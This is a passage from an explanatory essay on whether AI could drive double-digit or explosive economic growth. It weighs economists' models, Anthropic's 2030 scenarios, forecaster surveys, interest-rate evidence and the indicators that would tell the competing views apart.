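Output quadruples in the first 20 years, which no rich country has ever done, yet growth slows throughout. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a simpler calculation. If AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, total output would get a one-time rise of 20%. That estimate is generous, because it requires people to buy far more legal advice and banking. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be about 13%. But the calculation assumes that AI does not raise productivity in the other four-fifths of the economy.

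Spending on something can rise even as it gets cheaper. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, yet *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. If the elasticity in the table were above 1, the fast half would take a growing share of spending and growth would climb towards 30%.

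Measured growth can also miss much of what people gain, so automated research could transform their lives without producing 30% growth in the official figures. Coey (2025) describes an economy in which the output of computer code explodes while its share of spending falls to zero, and economic growth falls to zero with it. People in that economy could still be far richer than before. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that output statistics are a poor guide to which of two possible futures would leave people better off.

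### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly but consider growth above 10% a year in rich countries extremely unlikely within 10–15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, explosive growth of 30% a year is even less likely in that period, though they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

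Moll and Imas recommend guessing what people's income will be in 15 years and then working out the annual growth needed to reach it. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6%, which would make people a hundred times as rich after 30 years. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling income on schedule would take 6.1% a year for the next ten. This method is a good check on careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence against fast growth, since anyone's sense of a plausible income comes from a lifetime of slow growth.

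They accept that a textbook model can produce an explosion. They argue that it would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

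If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But the assumptions are connected. For example, automated research could produce better robots, which would speed up automation. In theory, machines that do all the work of production can also bring double-digit growth without explosive progress in technology. Moll and Imas's own textbook example works by replacing labour with capital.

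Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to become very good but to enter the economy more slowly, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Physical work also limits growth. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* classes 62% of American workers as knowledge workers. Suppose AI took over all their work within 15 years and did it at unlimited speed. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, output would eventually rise 2.6-fold if the displaced workers did nothing else, and sevenfold if they all moved into the remaining jobs. That would add about 7 or 14 percentage points, respectively, to annual growth over the period. Automating knowledge work alone could therefore produce double-digit growth, but only with extraordinary retraining or even faster automation. Potlogea and Ho are more optimistic,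 since in Epoch AI's model, growth reaches double digits with far less automation.

Some jobs are too messy to automate, some inputs are scarce, and people value some services because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards these human-provided services, much as 40% of American workers once moved off farms. Cunningham replies that for two centuries people have chosen machine-made goods over human-made ones, replacing local musicians with recordings and local furniture makers with catalogues. He adds that even if people kept paying for human services, the output of everything else would still double every year.

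Cunningham's second point is about quantities, but measured growth also depends on how people divide their spending. If people spent 95% of their incomes on human services that improved by 1% a year, and the rest on goods whose output doubled every year, the economy would grow by about 6%. The historical evidence is more persuasive, though it comes from a period when people could spend their savings on other human services. Trammell notes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that workers' share of income eventually falls towards zero in every standard model of automation. A lasting taste for human services would be a reason to doubt that prediction.

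**Buyers and investment.** In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, American output in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, but total pay barely changes. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who have to spend it or invest it. They could invest a great deal, because fast growth needs more equipment. If capital stays worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, growth of 10% a year requires investing 45% of output, compared with 29% for growth of 4.7%. Such a rate is possible, since China has invested more than 40% of its output for long periods. With more productive machines, an economy could need less investment. But if wages fell before new investment arrived, the economy could go through a slump before growth sped up.

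**Cyber incidents.** A single attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would lower growth for that year, but most of the loss would be temporary. Attacks could hold growth below 10% in an economy that would otherwise grow by 12% a year only if the share of output lost to them rose by about two percentage points every year. Of the five assumptions, this one is the least likely to determine by itself whether growth reaches 10%, although fear of attacks could also slow adoption.

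*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surprisingly supports Moll and Imas. In its model of the American economy up to 2030, faster innovation raises output per worker by well under 1%, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take time to accumulate. Almost all the growth comes from automating today's knowledge work.

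Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of innovation's effect a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek, Davidson and Halperin include that feedback and get a very different result. In September 2026 Korinek said that fully automating AI research might bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years" (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He was counting from full automation, and three years is the fast end of his range.

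Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task, so automation helps mainly by moving work to machines, which improve faster. Coey reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that their model predicts output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100, but objects that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI. Cunningham similarly objects that such models predict modest growth because they assume full automation is decades away. The disagreement is therefore partly about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which economists cannot determine from growth theory.

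Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms he and four others agreed in August. The fast-growth side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of winning. People on that side may think the chance is well above 20%, because the winnings would probably be worth less to them in an economy growing that fast.

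### What forecasters were asked

Amodei suggested in The New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push economic growth to 10–15%. This much-quoted range is less precise than it sounds. e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* quotes him as mentioning 5, 10 and 15%, and adding that there is no scientific way to calculate such numbers. Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but three doublings in the decade would require only 23% a year. Elon Musk's guess is easier to check. According to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*, he said in September 2026 that AI would roughly double American growth to 4% the following year.

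At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise output by a little under 1% in total over a decade, according to e15. Cunningham (2025) collected forecasts from both camps, including one that generative AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years.

In three scenarios published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated how large the American economy would be in 2030 if AI's abilities and adoption followed a given path.

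| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth by 2030 | Less than half a point above normal | About twice the normal rate | 15% a year |
| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out advanced robots. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work but does only about half of it by 2030. Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October that the American economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030. That number comes from the extreme scenario and is not a prediction, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and their median answers led to roughly the substantial scenario.

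The best survey of experts found much lower growth forecasts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with 1.7–2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

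Karger and colleagues also asked people to assume that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, automated researchers could finish years of research in months or days. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that the experts forecast growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Differences between the scenarios accounted for 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, so people disagreed far more about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy than about how capable AI would become.

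Cunningham finds the 3.5% hard to understand. One explanation he has heard is that such powerful AI could also do great economic damage. But even the experts' pessimistic forecasts, which they gave growth a 10% chance of falling below, were higher with rapid progress than without it. They evidently expected rapid progress to raise growth, but not by much. If they allowed for decades of slow adoption, the calculations above suggest they may have overestimated how much a delay matters when potential output grows fast enough. If they expected people to spend most of their extra income on human services, 3.5% is easier to defend.

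### What the economy shows in late 2026

American output per hour grew by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average, according to an early-2026 Economist article republished by Mint. Little of that growth came from people using AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero, excluding the effect of the investment boom. Jason Furman, the economist quoted earlier, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of the growth in output in the first half of 2025. His calculation doesn't subtract imported chips, so it overstates what the boom added to American production.

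Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the share of American working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. If AI makes people 15–30% more productive during those hours, this increase would raise overall productivity by 0.25–0.5%. The article considers this estimate too generous because it assumes that people put all the time they save to good use. In another survey, nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in productivity.

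Korinek said in September 2026 that AI still had no visible effect on the figures for growth, productivity and unemployment. Investment in AI remains its clearest economic effect. In November the forecasting firm Capital Economics warned that a retreat from this investment could slow American growth, but it thought a recession unlikely if demand for AI services held up (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026).

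US GDP statistics may also understate growth. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that they leave out most of the income the chip designer Nvidia earns in the United States. This omission would lower measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and the gap could reach two points by 2028. An error that large could hide a modest boom, but not growth of 15% or 30%.

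Financial markets might signal explosive growth before the growth statistics do. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the big technology firms' investment plans make sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises the result as output 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030, and treats the low end as the most useful benchmark because the higher figures depend on further, speculative booms. These are estimates of the growth needed to justify the spending, and the companies could be wrong to expect it.

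Interest rates reflect the views of many more investors. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher return. In the standard formula,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

where θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and certain growth of 15% gives 16%. Ten-year American government bonds paid only about 2% above inflation in 2025, so investors clearly did not regard a decade of explosive growth as likely.

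Investors may still have thought a boom possible. In the same formula, a one-in-five chance of ten years of 15% growth raises the ten-year rate only from 3% to about 4.6%, because the bond is worth most to investors if the boom never comes. A rise that small is hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. The brokerage Dolat Capital, quoted in the Tribune, said that much of the recent rise in bond yields was a rise in real rates, but it also pointed to heavy government borrowing and spending on defence and infrastructure.

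### Evidence that would separate the two views

So far the evidence fits both views. Both predict better AI models, enormous spending on data centres and little effect on productivity by late 2026. Anthropic's scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the company's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. Weak productivity in 2026 therefore doesn't show that Moll and Imas are right, nor does the investment boom show that Amodei is. Even if growth reaches 4% in 2027, as Musk predicts, more data centres could be the reason.

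More informative signs would be:

| What to watch | If growth stays at 5% or less | If growth is heading above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, excluding the building of data centres | Rises to 3 or 4% and levels off | Passes 5% and keeps rising |
| Spending on services that AI automates | Shrinks as their prices fall | Holds steady or grows |
| Workers' share of income | Stays near 60% or drifts down | Falls quickly towards 45% |
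| Pay outside knowledge work | Rises slightly faster than knowledge workers' pay | Pulls far ahead |
| Long-term real interest rates | Stay within a point or two of recent levels | Rise by several points |

Pay could be an especially early sign. In the extreme scenario for 2030, knowledge workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34% more. Electricians' pay would rise sharply because AI would make designs and permits plentiful but could not wire a building.

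New data might persuade people where arguments have not. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. After the two groups shared their reasoning, the AI experts stayed at 25%, and the expert forecasters went from 5% to 2.5%. In a later exercise, 22 people spent 20–80 hours each studying the other side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either. The article attributes this to the arguments on both sides being too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs.

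None of the signs in the table distinguishes automated research from automated office work, since either could raise productivity and lower workers' share of income. A better test would be whether productivity keeps rising quickly for years at firms that have already handed nearly all their knowledge work to AI. These firms have already had most of the one-off gain from the switch, so improving technology would be the more likely cause of continued rapid growth.
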